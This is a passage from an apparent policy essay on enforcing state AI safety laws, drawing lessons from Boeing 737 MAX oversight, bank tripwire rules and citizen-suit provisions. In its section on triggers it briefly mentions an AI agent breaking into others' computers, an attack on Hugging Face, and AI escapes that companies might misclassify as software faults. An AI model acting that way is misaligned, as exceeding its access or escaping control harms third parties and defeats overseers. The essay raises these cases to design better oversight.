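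In Illinois, complying with equivalent federal rules can also satisfy parts of the state's own law, including those on audits and incident reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This avoids duplicate work, but if the federal enforcer turned out to be timid, Illinois would be less useful as a second enforcer.

### Independent audits

An audit makes a case cheaper to bring and easier to win because someone outside the company has already examined the evidence. An attorney general who receives an audit report of a serious deviation also can't easily excuse inaction by claiming to have had no reason to investigate.

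Illinois will require its first audits from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence, checks on their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of having a company pay the people who check its work. The FAA let some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, approve designs on its behalf. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt "undue pressure". The House committee found four instances in which representatives had not acted in the FAA's interests. In one, four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the new software activated in a simulator, a delay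 the pilot considered "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

Boeing later tried to give these engineers more independence. In a follow-up survey, 49% said managers interfered less, but 45% saw no change, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*.

Illinois's auditors will be outsiders, so a developer can't block their promotion, but it can hire a different firm the next year. The state could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors itself or by requiring developers to keep the same auditor for several years. Even an auditor who doesn't fear being replaced will struggle to audit a promise of "proportionate" safeguards, because almost any safeguard might substantially comply with it.

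### Fixed triggers and the banks

A fixed trigger obliges an enforcer to act once a defined event occurs, which leaves less room to argue for leniency. American banking has tested one since the early 1990s. In 1991 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, testified that bank regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases. GAO's *Bank Supervision* proposed a "tripwire system" to force regulators to act.

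Congress created two new rules that year. The first, called prompt corrective action, concerns a bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses. Regulators must place each bank in one of five categories and take increasingly severe action as its capital falls. The second covers problems such as bad management and risky lending, which usually appear before capital falls, but it lets regulators decide whether to act.

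The 2008 financial crisis tested both rules. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, found that 489 of 8,494 insured banks fell below the minimum capital level between January 2006 and March 2010. Regulators generally followed the first rule, which limited their leniency and helped stop desperate banks from taking big risks to recover, but 291 of the 489 banks still failed. Most regulators rarely used the second rule, which was optional.

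GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) was more critical. Every bank that went through prompt corrective action and then failed caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. Relative to the banks' size, these losses were about the same as at failed banks that had never gone through the process. The two groups of banks may have differed in other ways, so the rule may still have reduced losses. The rule's main weakness was that it took effect late, because it relied on capital, which falls only after loans have gone bad. Over 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for more than a year on average. In many cases regulators still took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days.

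The same thing happened in 2023 at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. GAO notes that both had strong capital the year before they failed, so the trigger gave no warning. Supervisors had known of problems as early as 2018, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). The Federal Reserve began work on an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022 but had not finalized it when the bank failed the following March (GAO). GAO has recommended earlier triggers, based on signs such as poor management, but Congress had not adopted them by February 2026.

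Regulators mostly acted when the rule required them to, and often waited when they had discretion. That is a good argument for mandatory triggers, provided the triggering event comes early enough. In AI law, the definition of a serious incident resembles the capital rule, because much of it depends on harm that has already happened. Better triggers would be an AI agent breaking into someone else's computers or an auditor reporting a material deviation from a framework. The first would have obliged California to open an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face.

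Triggers can also make enforcers waste effort on trivial breaches. Suppose a state received 200 reports a year and had to spend ten working days on each. That would take 2,000 days, or about nine full-time investigators. If it spent one day checking each report and ten more on the most serious tenth, it would need 400 days, or about two investigators. The trigger should therefore require the enforcer to look into an incident but not require it to sue.

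Companies may also avoid setting off a trigger. Some banks were slow to admit that their loans had lost value, which made their capital look healthier than it was. An AI company could similarly classify an escape as a software fault, so someone outside the company needs to check how it classifies incidents.

The banking law's second trigger requires an inspector general to review how the regulator supervised a bank whose failure caused a material loss to the insurance fund. An equivalent review for AI could uncover internal papers that show whether competitiveness pressure had stopped an enforcement case.

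### Whistleblowers and private lawsuits

Whistleblowers make an enforcer less dependent on what the company chooses to disclose. A whistleblower gave the House committee Boeing's 2016 survey. But a complaint that stays inside the company may achieve nothing. In 2016, one of Boeing's authorised representatives asked whether pilots could cope if the new software activated repeatedly, and how a faulty sensor would affect it. Repeated activation and a faulty sensor were central factors in both crashes. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the representative did not tell the FAA.

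Illinois has the most detailed whistleblower rules of the three states. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting system, update the employee who made the report every month and give directors a summary every quarter. Employees can also call a hotline at the Attorney General's office. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

An enforcer's own staff may need protection as well. The lawyers who wanted to bring a case are the people most likely to know if competitiveness pressure stopped it. In the FAA survey, 34% of respondents gave fear of retribution as a reason why colleagues didn't report safety problems.

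Private lawsuits don't depend on the enforcer, so they protect against every kind of pressure on it. But a company that skips a safeguard may not have harmed anyone yet, and courts usually require plaintiffs to show harm. Private lawyers may also pick the cases that promise the largest settlements. If every loosely worded sentence in a framework could lead to a lawsuit, developers would promise as little as possible.

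As a compromise, America's Clean Water Act lets citizens sue a polluter, but only after giving the government 60 days' notice, and not if the government is already pursuing the case diligently. A similar rule for AI would give the attorney general the first chance to act. California has taken only a partial step by allowing private suits over retaliation, in which employees can recover their legal fees, according to Wilson Sonsini.

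### The same complaint under two rules

Suppose the company in the earlier example promised only "proportionate" safeguards in its framework, and an employee reports the missing filter to an attorney general. With the same figures as before, suing has an expected benefit of $5 million (a 50% chance of a win worth $10 million to the public) and costs $6 million ($4 million for the case and $2 million in political trouble).

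An attorney general with full discretion can drop a case without announcing it. An employee who reported the problem may then never hear back, and other companies learn nothing about what "proportionate" means.

Suppose the law requires the attorney general to publish an anonymised summary of the complaint within 90 days, along with either a decision to proceed or the reasons for stopping. In the first weeks, the office asks for the safety staff's recommendation and the managers' reply. If the company stalls, the office can say so publicly and take a short extension. By the deadline, the office has to explain how it interpreted the clause, which documents it examined and whether the effect on the industry influenced its decision.

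Dropping the case can now draw political criticism. If the evidence looks reasonable and the published reasons look thin, the attorney general might pay $1.5 million to avoid that criticism. That amount counts in favour of suing, so the comparison becomes $6.5 million against $6 million, and the case goes ahead. If the chance of winning were only 20%, an honest explanation that the evidence was weak would attract little criticism, and the office would still drop the case. The duty therefore has most effect on cases that political pressure would otherwise have stopped.

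The attorney general might also have a good reason connected with competitiveness, such as classified advice that a delay would help a hostile government. The office could then state the reason in general terms and let a legislative committee examine the details in private.

The duty to publish reasons fails if the office can write "insufficient evidence" every time, so someone such as an inspector general should be able to check the published reasons against the file. Publication can also discourage companies from volunteering information. The 1996 aviation law addressed this problem by letting the FAA withhold safety information that companies had volunteered if disclosing it would deter others from doing the same.

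The duty to publish reasons offsets pressure to be lenient, but the greater danger is that it leads the office to bring weak cases when the public wants harsh enforcement. Suppose the chance of winning is only 20%, but the public is so angry with AI companies that the attorney general would pay $5 million to avoid announcing that the case is closed. The comparison is then $7 million against $6 million, so the office sues, even though it will spend $4 million of public money on a case with an expected value of $2 million. The company may delay a useful product while it defends itself, and the office's few specialists are unavailable for a stronger case.
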